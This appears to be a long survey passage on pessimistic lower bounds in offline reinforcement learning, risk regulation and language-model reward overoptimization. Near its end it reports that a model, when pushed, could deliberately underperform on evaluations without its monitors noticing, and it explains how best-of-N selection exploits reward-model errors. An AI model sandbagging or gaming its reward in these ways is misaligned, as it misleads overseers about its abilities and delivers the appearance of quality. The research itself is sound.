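| 1 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.26 | 0.88 |

The true Γ is 9, because the odds of treatment are 9 to 1 for fit patients and 1 to 1 in the log. At Γ = 1.5, both bounds are wrong, and the analyst would approve a useless drug. At Γ just above 2, the bounds cross, and the analyst keeps the baseline. So the analyst can make the right decision with an inaccurate Γ as long as it is large enough, but can't verify from the data that it is.

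Kallus and Zhou choose the policy with the best worst-case result relative to a baseline. They prove that if Γ is large enough, the learned policy is worse than the baseline by at most a sampling error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of records. Adding records does not shrink the range due to hidden causes.

To choose Γ, an analyst can delete the recorded variables one at a time and see how much the estimated odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, Kallus and Zhou found that few variables apart from age changed the odds by more than a factor of about 1.2. Someone who believes that no missing variable matters as much as age might set Γ to 1.2. They also suggest training policies with several values of Γ and scoring each policy under the other values. A policy trained with Γ = 1.14 stayed safe up to 1.2 and lost little if the hidden causes were weaker, while one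 trained with 1.05 could do harm at 1.1.

The policies were trained on 48,458 women from the observational study and scored on 13,594 from the randomized trial. The outcome was blood pressure, adjusted by a hypothetical treatment benefit of varying size. When this benefit was moderate, standard methods did worse than the baseline of treating no one, while the new method did better than the baseline for some values of Γ. When treatment was bad for almost everyone, the new method mostly kept to the baseline and avoided harm. When treatment was good for almost everyone, standard methods did better because the new one treated too few women. The use of a randomized trial makes this unusually strong evidence about hidden causes, although the outcome was partly artificial.

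### Hidden causes over many decisions

*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the same odds limit to decisions that continue indefinitely. But *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) proves that in some problems with long sequences of decisions, no estimate converges to the true value, even with a limit on the hidden cause, and that the unavoidable error grows with the number of steps.

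Much of this work assumes that the hidden cause does not carry over from one step to the next. A patient's unrecorded frailty violates that assumption because it persists from day to day. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) offers a partial check with diagnostics that use the observed data to help decide how much recent history to include in the state. That history can capture some of the effect of a lasting hidden cause.

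If the log contains the right extra variables, an analyst may be able to correct for the hidden cause instead of bounding its effect. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the action. For example, a doctor's shift might change which drug a patient gets without otherwise affecting recovery. The method then adds pessimism to handle the remaining sampling error. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (2022) also combines pessimism with a correction for hidden causes, in problems where the log shows only part of the state. Both methods replace the assumption of no hidden causes with assumptions about the extra variables or the observations, and these also need to be justified.

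### How often approximate bounds fail

Even with a perfect log, a bound that relies on an approximation can fail too often. Thomas and colleagues call a deployment test "semi-safe" if it rests on a false but reasonable assumption, such as that the average return is normally distributed. In the skewed data they simulated, however, the t and bootstrap bounds failed about 5% of the time or less. In *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018) used t-tests to approve several policies at once, with a correction for multiple candidates. They measured error rates well below 5% in three simulated problems.

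The rare extreme values in those simulations were large gains. Rare large losses have the opposite effect. Suppose a policy earns 1 in 99% of episodes and loses 99 in the rest, so its true value is 0. In 100 episodes, there is a 37% chance of seeing no loss. The sample standard deviation is then zero, and both the t bound and the bootstrap bound equal 1. With 300 episodes, the t bound still fails about 20% of the time, because it stays above zero when the sample contains one loss or none. Hoeffding's bound holds, since it uses the known range of outcomes, but with 100 episodes its margin is 12. The observed data may not show that a loss of 99 is possible, so the analyst has to know this from elsewhere.

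Records that depend on one another also make a bound too high. If 1,000 records come from 100 patients, and each patient's ten outcomes are identical, the log contains only 100 independent trials. An analyst who treats the records as 1,000 independent trials gets a Hoeffding margin of 0.04 instead of 0.12. With a true success rate of 0.5, the nominal 95% bound then fails about 24% of the time. The dependence is easy to detect if the log identifies the patients.

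Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, studied bounds that use a learned model of the environment. Their bootstrap fits a model to each resampled log and estimates the target policy's value by simulating the policy in that model. In two test problems, the bounds failed at roughly the allowed 5% rate or less, but with only two episodes every method could exceed that rate.

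More episodes don't correct a model of the wrong form. In one problem, where a point moves past a series of cliffs, Hanna and colleagues deliberately fitted a model that could not represent the true motion. The bound settled too low, which was safe but more cautious than necessary. They warn that a wrong model could equally make it settle too high. In principle the analyst could subtract a limit on the model's bias, but the limit they derive is so loose that it would cancel the advantage of using a model. They suggest testing the model's predictions on held-out episodes, weighted towards the situations that the target policy would produce.

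In preliminary experiments, bootstrap bounds on importance-weighted returns were overconfident until Hanna and colleagues rescaled the returns to lie between 0 and 1. Weights close to zero pull the estimate towards zero, as clipping does, so the error falls on the safe side only if zero is the worst possible return.

Estimates that divide by the total weight have a different bias. With few episodes, they are close to the value of the logging policy, so if the target policy is worse than the logging policy, its lower bound can be too high. Hanna and colleagues note that this does little harm when the bound is used to test whether the target policy beats the logging policy, since the bound should still be below the logging policy's value.

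### When several networks agree and are wrong

Deep networks have no simple formula for a confidence bound, so developers often train an ensemble and measure how much its predictions disagree. A common rule takes the average prediction minus some multiple of the standard deviation across networks. But disagreement doesn't reveal errors that all the networks share, and they usually have the same structure and training data, with only their random starting weights being different.

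In the earlier dose example, a straight line predicted an outcome of 0.95 at the full dose, where the true outcome was 0. If an analyst fits many lines to fresh samples of 1,000 patients, the lines' predictions at the full dose differ by only about 0.02. Subtracting ten times that amount lowers the prediction only to 0.75, so the error still falls on the unsafe side.

Many ensemble Q-learning methods compute one pessimistic training target from the whole ensemble and train every member on it. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that this can make the final estimate optimistic.

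Suppose the networks learn values at doses 1 and 2 and extrapolate to dose 3 along a straight line. The prediction there is twice the value at dose 2 minus the value at dose 1. If the networks disagree only about dose 1, pessimism lowers the shared target there, say by 1. Every network's prediction at dose 3 then rises by 1. If their remaining disagreement at dose 3 is 0.5, subtracting it leaves the estimate 0.5 higher than it would be with no pessimism.

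With independent targets, each network uses its own estimate of later rewards. If the networks' estimates for dose 1 differ by 1, their estimates for dose 3 also differ by 1, and the rule subtracts this difference once, at the end. The penalty can never be negative. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, the shared method adds up penalties that may be positive or negative, while the independent method computes the spread only after following the later steps.

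They then simulated 1,000 random problems with linear models, five episodes of five steps each, and a discount of 0.5. After they excluded runs in which training could diverge, 221 of the remaining runs had at least one state and action where the shared method's penalty was in fact a bonus.

The choice between shared and independent targets also mattered on standard benchmarks. In the harder mazes of D4RL, ensembles with shared targets failed completely. An ensemble of 64 networks with independent targets scored 72.6 and 71.4 in the two largest mazes, where conservative Q-learning had scored about 15. The two versions differed by two lines of code. On logs from walking and running robots, an ensemble of four networks whose shared targets were based on the standard deviation did worse than a single network.

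Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried ensembles that need less compute because their members share most of their weights. These worked on easier tasks but failed in the mazes under most settings. Even fully separate networks needed an extra penalty like the one in conservative Q-learning when the log was narrow. If the log contains only expert actions, none of the networks has been trained on a bad action, so their disagreement gives little indication of how bad one would be.

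Independent targets guarantee only that the estimate is below the ensemble's average. If all the networks share an error, that average can be far too high, as in the dose example. In the mazes, Ghasemipour and colleagues subtracted four or eight standard deviations, a number they chose by performance. For a normal distribution, 1.645 would be enough for a 95% bound. Their scores are good evidence that using disagreement between the networks helps train better policies, but they don't measure how often the estimates were below the true value.

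### Wider margins and fresh data

Defenders of pessimism can reply that these failures call for a wider margin. The analyst can consider every set of probabilities within some distance of those in the log and report the lowest value that any of them gives. Wang, Gao and Zha (2020), in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, develop such distributionally robust estimates for long sequences of decisions. Their motivating example is a medicine that researchers test on young, healthy people and doctors later give to the elderly.

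Suppose 80% of the patients in a trial are young and recover 70% of the time, and the rest are elderly and recover 40% of the time. The overall recovery rate is 64%. If the share of elderly patients could rise by up to 30 percentage points, the worst-case rate is 55%. Wang and colleagues prove that their estimates are valid confidence bounds, even when the environment changes, if they allow a large enough distance between the data and the true population. The amount of data helps determine how much distance to allow for sampling error, but the analyst has to judge how much the population might change. This kind of bound can also hold when someone has deliberately corrupted the data, as long as the altered records stay within the chosen distance.

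A margin wide enough to protect against almost any error also rules out almost every option. With Γ = 9, the lower bound in the drug example would be 0.26 even if the drug did raise recovery to 76%. Kallus and Zhou describe a less severe version that also limits the total change in the weights, for cases where hidden causes affect only a few patients.

Fresh test data help with a different problem, the optimizer's curse, which affects even bounds that allow for hidden causes. In *Kernel Conditional Moment Constraints for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023), researchers trained a policy to maximize a sensitivity lower bound. The bound rose above the policy's true value when computed on the training data, but stayed below it on separate test data. If the test data come from the same doctors, however, they contain the same hidden causes, and only the sensitivity limit protects against those.

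A small randomized trial removes more of the assumptions. If a computer assigns patients to the new policy or the baseline at random, the analyst knows the probabilities, and frailty can't affect who gets which policy. The trial still can't rule out later drift or show that the result applies to a different population.

### Checking a bound against later outcomes

Once a policy is running, its owner can compare the bound with the results. Suppose the lower bound on the success rate was 0.60, and the policy then handles 1,000 independent cases drawn from the population the bound covers. Hoeffding's margin is about 0.04 at the 5% level. If the policy succeeds in 55% of cases, an upper bound on its true rate is 0.59, which is good evidence that the original bound was too high. If it succeeds in 65%, a new lower bound is 0.61, so the original one held. A success rate of 62% is within the margin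 of 0.60, so it doesn't settle whether the original bound held.

One correct bound doesn't validate the method that produced it, because even a poor method is right much of the time. A method with a true failure rate of 20% would produce four correct bounds in a row 41% of the time. It takes 59 independent bounds without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. A valid method for 95% bounds will sometimes fail, but it would produce 11 or more failures in 100 independent bounds only about 1% of the time, so a method that fails that often is probably faulty.

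These counts have to include policies that the test rejected. An organization that checks only approved policies sees the bounds that came out high, which are more likely to be wrong. Small trials of rejected policies, like those the online shop could run, would correct this. The checks also need to cover the conditions in which the next bound will apply. A clean record from a stable period is weak evidence about a bound used after the patients, the doctors or the market have changed.

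## Can pessimism hide a real risk?

A lower bound can hold exactly as stated and still leave people wrong about a danger. It applies only to what the analyst recorded as reward, and it doesn't show whether that was the right thing to record. It can also steer people towards a harmful baseline or the smaller of two risks.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used offline methods to train policies on logs with one of three deliberately wrong rewards: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed. They then scored the policies by the true reward. In all, they trained about 16,000 policies on logs from three simulated robots in D4RL, 15 robot-arm tasks and a set of safety tests.

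At each step, the one-legged robot's true reward is 1 for staying upright plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The reversed reward therefore penalizes staying upright and moving forward. The table shows scores for ATAC, a method that trains a policy against deliberately pessimistic Q-values. On the D4RL scale, an expert scores 100.

| Log | Logged behavior | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
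|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot, medium policy | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| One-legged robot, many policies | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Two-legged robot, medium policy | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Running robot, medium and expert policies | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Running robot, expert policy | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the first log, the policies trained on wrong rewards all scored higher than the one trained on the true reward. They kept the robot upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps, compared with 808 for the true reward and 457 in the log. Plain imitation scored 53.3, so ATAC did more than copy the log.

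The other methods gave mixed results. On the two-legged robot's medium log, conservative Q-learning scored 81.4 with the true reward and between 1 and 15 with the wrong ones. But Li and colleagues had also deleted the robot's falls from the logs with wrong rewards. When they deleted the falls and kept the true reward, conservative Q-learning scored 2.1, so the wrong rewards may not explain its low scores. The decision transformer, which has no pessimism to adjust, scored between 62 and 64 on the first log with all four rewards, so a method can be insensitive to the reward without being pessimistic.

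### How the log can stand in for the reward

A pessimistic method assumes the worst about situations the logged data doesn't cover. Suppose an episode has ten steps, the reversed reward is −1 at each step, and the method assumes −2 for every step outside the data. A policy that stays within the data for the whole episode scores −10, while one that leaves after five steps scores −15. The method therefore selects the policy that stays, even though every recorded reward is negative. If it assumed 0 outside the data, it would select a policy that leaves as soon as possible.

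Li and colleagues call this preference a survival instinct. They show that, with enough pessimism, a method approximately solves the problem

maximize V_r̃(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0

Here r̃ is the logged reward, which may be wrong, and c is a penalty of 1 for any state and action that the logging process never produces. The proof covers every reward function that matches r̃ on the data and may be much lower elsewhere. A sufficiently pessimistic method does nearly as well as any well-covered policy under all of these functions. One of them is r̃ − λc, which subtracts a large penalty λ for leaving the data, so the learned policy must rarely leave it.

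How good the policy is then depends on the log. Li and colleagues call a log positively biased if, for any of the wrong rewards under consideration, every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem is also nearly optimal under the true reward. If the worst such policy falls short of the best policy by ε, the learned policy's loss is at most ε plus terms that shrink with more data and more pessimism. The log must also cover the best policy's states and actions.

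An expert's log has this bias because a policy can stay within it only by acting like the expert. A poor policy's log can have it too, if bad runs end early. The one-legged robot's episodes stop when it falls, so the long runs are the good ones, and a policy that stays within the data for 1,000 steps has to hop along without falling. The running robot's episodes all last 1,000 steps, so a policy can stay within its mixed log whether it runs well or badly. This explains why the wrong rewards did so much damage there.

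People can create the bias without meaning to. For the robot arm, Li and colleagues ended each episode when the arm succeeded and marked the goal as reached, while failed attempts timed out after 500 steps. ATAC then learned to insert a peg, succeeding 82% of the time with the true reward and 83–92% with wrong rewards, compared with 58% for imitation. In the original tasks, successes and failures both last 500 steps, and the data generally don't have this bias.

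### Robustness, or a fault that nobody sees

Li and colleagues see these results as encouraging because a pessimistic method can succeed if either the reward is right or the log is positively biased, a property they call double robustness. They also argue that the method is safe without any special safety mechanism when the log contains only safe states and some safe policy stays within them. Under those conditions, a developer could train a medical system without first collecting examples of harm.

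They tested this on 16 safety tasks by deleting every record with a safety cost and training two unmodified methods on the rest. ATAC kept within the cost limit on nine tasks, counting one where it was right at the limit. The best specialized method for each task did so on seven. But on the four tasks that involve circling, ATAC's costs were about three to six times the limit. Whoever deletes the dangerous records also has to know which ones they are, and so supplies much of the safety information that the reward lacks.

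A policy's good behavior can be weak evidence that the reward it was trained on is correct. Developers often check a reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. Suppose a correct reward leads to a good policy 95% of the time and a faulty one does so 90% of the time. A tester who starts with even odds and sees a good policy can raise the probability that the reward is correct only from 50% to about 51%.

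The fault can then surface when someone improves the data. Suppose treatment A succeeded in 70% of 1,000 records and treatment B in two of four. A programmer has accidentally scored failures as 1 and successes as 0, so the averages become 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B. With a penalty of 1/√n, A scores 0.27 and B scores 0, and the hospital correctly chooses A. It then collects 400 records of B, which still succeeds half the time. B's score rises to 0.45, and the hospital switches to the worse treatment even though the reward hasn't changed. Li and colleagues likewise warn that a more diverse log can hurt performance when the reward is poor.

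### Testing with rewards that are known to be wrong

Li and colleagues propose training on wrong rewards as a routine check. They run the same method with zero, random and reversed rewards, score each policy by the true reward, and compute

bias = J* / max( J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_reversed), 0 )

where J* is an estimate of the best achievable score. With J* = 100, ATAC's results give 11.8 for the one-legged robot's medium log, 1.9 for its log of many policies and 1.7 for the running robot's mixed log. The measure is infinite if even the worst of the three policies reaches J*. A high number means that good performance on this log is poor evidence that a method can pursue rewards, and Li and colleagues want researchers to compute it for new benchmarks.

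The most useful way to check a reward is to compare the intended reward with the wrong ones. On the first log, the intended reward did worse than all three wrong rewards, so the result doesn't support it. On the running robot's mixed log, it did 50 points better than the reversed reward, so it clearly influenced the policy, but it could still be incorrect. A reward that leaves out a rare side effect could pass just as easily, because the check only detects whether the reward matters. An error in a reward that matters will also do more damage.

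The check also needs a reliable way to score the policies. Li and colleagues had a simulator and the true reward, and they used both to choose how pessimistic each method should be for each wrong reward. An engineer with only the wrong reward could not make that choice, so the published scores probably overstate how well a developer would do by accident. Without a simulator, the engineer can at least compare the actions the policies choose on held-out records. If the policy trained on zeros nearly always agrees with the policy trained on the intended reward, most of the behavior comes from the log.

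### Logs that favor the wrong behavior

The same tendency to stay close to the data can work against the user. Like the pessimistic clinic, a method with the correct reward may still reject a better treatment that the log barely covers. Li and colleagues caution that the correct reward will not produce the desired behavior when the data is biased against what the user wants.

They give social bias as an example. If loan officers rarely approved applicants from one group, a pessimistic method has little evidence about approving them and tends to continue the practice. Changing the reward to value equal treatment may not help, since the penalty comes from the missing records. *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, a shorter account by the same researchers, advises that when collecting data, what is left out matters as much as what is included. Engineers can easily fill the gap in the robot logs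 by collecting more runs, but a bank would have to start approving some of the applicants it used to reject.

### When the baseline does harm

A deployment test that approves no candidate leaves the old policy in place. Chittepu and colleagues, who tested language models this way, explicitly assume that this outcome is safe. They set g, the measure of unacceptable behavior, to zero whenever their algorithm returns no solution, regardless of how the old model behaves.

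Suppose a hospital will accept a policy that harms at most 5% of patients. Its present policy harms 10% and a candidate harms 2%. With 100 test cases, the candidate passes an exact test at the 5% level only if it harms no more than one patient, which happens 40% of the time. In the other 60%, the hospital keeps a policy that does twice the permitted harm, and this counts as a safe result under the formal guarantee. If the hospital had instead tested each policy on 100 patients and chosen the one with fewer harms, it would have picked the candidate about 99% of the time.

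A sensible argument for favoring the old policy is that its harms are familiar, while a new one may have side effects that 100 cases can't reveal. This justifies some extra caution about the candidate. But the hospital can weigh that caution against the 8-point difference in harm only if it has measured the old policy too. The simplest remedy is to hold the old policy to the same limit as the candidate. If the old policy fails, "no solution found" should trigger a search for something better.

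Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, made a similar complaint about government regulators, warning that they may block changes that reduce risk, "freezing us into a hazardous present". Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, describe how a regulator faced the problem with leaded gasoline. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a sharp cut in lead, estimating that this would spare 150,000 children from potentially hazardous lead levels and possibly prevent 5,000 deaths a year among middle-aged men. Critics objected that refiners would probably replace the lead with more benzene, which causes cancer.

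The two risk estimates were not comparable. For benzene, the agency took the cancer rate among workers who breathed several hundred parts per million and extended it in a straight line down to a few parts per billion. For lead, it counted only effects that studies had documented near current exposures, and its estimate of deaths covered only white men aged 40 to 59. Caution about benzene could therefore have led the agency to keep lead in fuel. The agency still tightened the lead limit in 1985, partly because even the inflated benzene estimate came to fewer than four cancers a year from service stations. Further analysis also suggested that cutting lead would reduce benzene emissions overall, because leaded fuel was ruining cars' catalytic converters.

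### How unequal margins reverse priorities

Pessimistic estimates can rank risks in the wrong order unless an agency overstates them all by the same factor. Suppose two pesticides each protect half the farms in a region, and the first causes one death a year while the second causes three. The agency overstates the first risk tenfold and the second twofold, so it reports 10 deaths a year for the first and 6 for the second, and bans the first. If the affected farms switch to the second pesticide, deaths rise from four a year to six. Banning the second and switching its farms to the first would have cut deaths to two. Nichols and Zeckhauser make this argument with similar figures, and point out that the damage is greatest when one product replaces the other.

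Much of the difference comes from multiplying cautious assumptions. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor doubles each one, the result is 32 times too high. The EPA converted doses from mice to people by body surface instead of weight, which raised the estimated risk about 13-fold (about sixfold for rats). It also used the most sensitive species tested, a rule that inflates the estimate further with each added species because of the optimizer's curse. For one dry-cleaning chemical, analysts who tried two values for each of three factors got risk estimates that differed by up to a factor of 35,000.

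Using the same confidence level doesn't make the margins equal. Suppose one drug harmed none of ten patients and another harmed 200 of 1,000. The 95% upper bound is 26% for the first and, by Hoeffding's inequality, 24% for the second. Ranking by upper bounds therefore makes the first drug look more dangerous, though its posterior mean, as in the antidote example, is only 8%. The high bound is a good reason to study the first drug further, but not to act on it before the second, which harmed a fifth of its patients.

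Nichols and Zeckhauser want agencies to rank risks by their expected values. If experts think there is a 90% chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is 1.9 in 100,000. That is about a fifth of the cautious estimate of 1 in 10,000, but nearly double the most likely one, because the expected value includes the worse case.

### The defense of cautious defaults

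Defenders of upper bounds argue that missing a carcinogen may kill people, while an unnecessary rule mostly costs money. Nichols and Zeckhauser reply that the cautious choice can also lead to deaths. Suppose one chemical carries a yearly cancer risk of 1 in 10,000, while another is harmless with 95% probability and otherwise carries a risk of 1 in 1,000. Comparing worst cases makes the first look safer, but the second has half the expected risk, 1 in 20,000. Since someone exposed to either chemical will get cancer or not, a dislike of gambling gives that person no reason to accept the higher probability.

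The argument is harder to dismiss for a whole society. Among 100,000 people, the first chemical causes about ten cancers a year, while the second has a 5% chance of causing 100. Someone who thinks 100 cancers at once are much more than ten times as bad as ten might choose the first. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt that view, and add that even people who hold it should give more weight to large disasters instead of overstating their probability.

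A better defense of fixed defaults is that nobody knows the probabilities. Nichols and Zeckhauser concede that there is no objective way to judge which method is right for extending results from high doses to low ones, or from animals to people. For now, an expected value at those steps would have to come from experts' personal judgments, and a company or a minister can pressure experts more easily than they can change a published rule.

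Regulators also disputed how cautious they had been. *Risk Assessment at OSHA*, a letter replying to the article, says that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, had used best estimates, not upper bounds. If so, OSHA's estimates of workplace risk and the EPA's estimates of pollution risk had very different safety margins, which makes them even harder to compare. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, OSHA's director of health standards also challenged the charge in Congress that risk experts were overcautious. But Resources' *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* reported in the late 1980s that every proposed reevaluation so far had lowered the estimated risk, generally about tenfold. Those substances may not be typical, since someone had a reason to reopen each case.

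Cautious defaults are easiest to defend when an agency is deciding whether one substance meets a fixed limit, and they do the most harm when it is choosing between two risks. An agency can support both kinds of decision by publishing an expected value beside the upper bound and ranking risks by the expected value.

### Lower bounds on what an AI model can do

Underestimating an AI model's ability is cautious when a company is deciding whether the model is good enough for its customers, but dangerous when a developer is deciding whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that its capability evaluations "represent a lower bound on potential capabilities". Better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more. OpenAI attached nearly the same caveat to its tests of the previous model, GPT-5.6.

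When a score is a lower bound on a model's ability, a score above the danger threshold shows that the model is dangerous, but a score below it can't show that the model is safe, because the true ability could still be above the threshold. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its highest risk level, Critical, for cybersecurity, and a lower bound is enough to support that conclusion. It also concluded that Astra had not reached the lower level, High, for the ability to improve AI systems, which needs an upper bound.

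Safety training makes the problem worse, because refusals to answer dangerous questions count as wrong answers. OpenAI therefore also reports what Astra would have scored if every refusal had counted as correct. The table shows both scores as percentages for OpenAI's four tests of whether a model could help a novice with laboratory work.

| Test | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals count as right | Threshold |
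|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8 | 63.1 | 31 |
| Published protocols | 41.4 | 45.4 | 54 |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3 | 90.0 | 80 |
| Unpublished protocols | 48.4 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

The adjustment changes the result only for the test of tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up by working in a laboratory. That test has 60 questions, so the two scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers, and the 16 questions Astra refused account for the difference. Astra got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%. If it would have done equally well on the questions it refused, even a neutral estimate is above the threshold. With three of the four adjusted scores above their thresholds, OpenAI treats the model as High risk in biology.

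Counting refusals as successes also creates unequal margins. A model that refused all 60 questions would score 100%, however little it knew. OpenAI says that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training. For its tests of more advanced biological skills, OpenAI also ran a version of Astra that doesn't refuse such requests. That version's results are more informative, but not always higher. On predicting how mutations change a protein, it scored 0.35 and the ordinary model 0.40, both below the threshold of 0.60.

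OpenAI calls the adjusted score a "conservative upper bound", but it is an upper bound only with respect to refusals. It doesn't allow for the better prompting or extra training that OpenAI says could reveal more ability. Asking more questions wouldn't fix this, because it reduces only the sampling error. Testers can roughly estimate the missing margin by recording how much the score rises each time they put in more effort. If it rises from 50% to 60% to 70%, being below a threshold of 80% offers little reassurance.

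That method assumes the model is trying. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing. OpenAI did not report that Astra did this unprompted in these biology tests. But a model that consistently held back would produce a low, stable score at every level of effort, as testers would also expect from a model that lacks the ability.

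## Does pessimism stop language models exploiting their reward models?

Pessimism reduces language models' exploitation of their reward models but doesn't end it. It works best when a reward model's errors are concentrated in unusual answers, because developers can detect those answers and discount their scores. It does little when the errors occur in ordinary-looking answers, or when several reward models make the same errors.

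### A score that rises while quality falls

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual way to build a reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a model whose scores r₁ and r₂ predict which answer people prefer:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If one answer scores one point higher than another, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 73%. Developers use the scores to train a language model or to choose among its answers. The simplest way to choose is best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from the language model and returns the one with the highest score.

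Suppose half of a model's answers to a problem are correct and score 0.8, while 49% are wrong and score 0.2. The remaining 1% are also wrong but have some feature that the reward model overrates, so they score 1. Best-of-N returns a correct answer if the N sampled answers include at least one correct answer and no overrated ones, which has probability 0.99ᴺ − 0.49ᴺ.

| Answers drawn | Average winning score | Correct |
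|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 50% |
| 6 | 0.80 | 93% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 37% |
| 512 | 1.00 | 1% |

Researchers call this pattern reward overoptimization or reward hacking. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured it in *From Curiosity to Caution* with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and a reward model called OASST. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy reached 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On the harder reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

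A better reward model delays overoptimization but does not eliminate it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, describe a 2023 study in which Gao and colleagues used a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Overoptimization persisted regardless of the smaller reward model's size or how much data it was trained on.

### The largest of many noisy scores

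Best-of-N picks the largest of many noisy estimates, so the optimizer's curse applies. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, bound the effect for K candidate answers. Leaving aside any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

√(2v · ln K)

Here v measures the spread of the scoring errors, and for normally distributed errors it is their variance. With v = 1, the bound is 2.1 for ten answers and 3.7 for 1,000. On average, the winner's true quality is below the best candidate's by at most twice the bound.

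The optimizer's curse alone doesn't explain why quality falls. Suppose true quality and scoring error are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of one. With ten answers, the highest-scoring one is overrated by 1.09 on average, and its true quality is also 1.09 above the average answer's. With 1,000 answers, both figures rise to 2.29, so drawing more answers still helps. Quality falls only if very high scores are more likely to come from errors than from good answers, as in the example with the overrated 1%. A remedy therefore has to identify which high scores are unreliable.

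### Combining several reward models

One way to find unreliable scores is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste and colleagues tested three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed in June 2026 that all three are limits or approximations of one formula:

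r̃ = −β · log E[ exp(−r/β) ]

The expectation is over the possible rewards r for an answer, such as the scores from the different reward models. The formula is the solution to a problem in which an adversary changes the probabilities of these rewards to lower their average, subject to a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the original ones. The adversary minimizes the sum of the average reward and the penalty by multiplying each reward's probability by exp(−r/β) and rescaling the results to add up to one. The minimum of this sum is r̃.

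Suppose two equally likely reward models give an answer scores of 0 and 2. With β = 1, the adversary raises the probability of the score of 0 from 50% to 88%. The average reward drops to 0.24, and adding the penalty of 0.33 gives r̃ = 0.57, compared with the original mean of 1. The table compares the formula with the variance rule, which for a matching β is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

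| β | Formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | −4.00 |

When β is large, the penalty for changing the probabilities keeps them almost unchanged, so r̃ approaches the mean. When β is small, the adversary can put nearly all the probability on the lowest reward, so r̃ approaches the minimum. β can therefore change which answer scores higher. If both reward models give a second answer a reward of 0.8, the first answer scores higher with β = 10 and the second scores higher with β = 1.

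The variance rule matches the full formula exactly if the possible rewards follow a normal distribution. For other distributions, it can be far too pessimistic when β is small, as when it gave a score of −4 to an answer that no reward model scored below 0. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few reward models. With five, the estimate is typically off by about 71% of the true variance. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles, because the full formula depends on details of the distribution that are even harder to estimate.

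The case for pessimism has to rest on evidence that high, uncertain scores are usually mistakes, because the formula also has an optimistic version. Removing both minus signs gives that version, which produces a score of 1.43 in the example with β = 1. Hahami and colleagues derive it from a Bayesian argument with no adversary.

### Errors that all the reward models share

Like the ensembles that estimate Q-values, an ensemble of reward models can't correct an error that all its members make. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced overoptimization both when used to train a language model and when used to choose among its finished answers. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, the later and much shorter stage of training. But language models could still exploit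 every ensemble in some ways because its members made similar errors.

Afrin and Shihab's analysis shows how little extra members can help. Let σ² be the variance of each reward model's error and ρ the average correlation between the errors of two models. The variance of the error in the mean of J scores is

σ² · ( 1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J )

With ρ = 0.5, five reward models reduce the variance to 60% of σ² and 100 reduce it to 50.5%. Even an unlimited number would not reduce it below 50%, the level reached with two independent models.

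The same correlation makes disagreement between reward models a misleading measure of their error. If five models have independent errors with variance 1, their mean score has an error variance of 0.2, and the variance of the scores around that mean averages 0.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the error variance of the mean rises to 0.92, while the variance around it falls to 0.08. A penalty based on disagreement therefore shrinks as the ensemble becomes less reliable. Taking the lowest score doesn't help either when every model overrates an answer, because the lowest score is then also too high.

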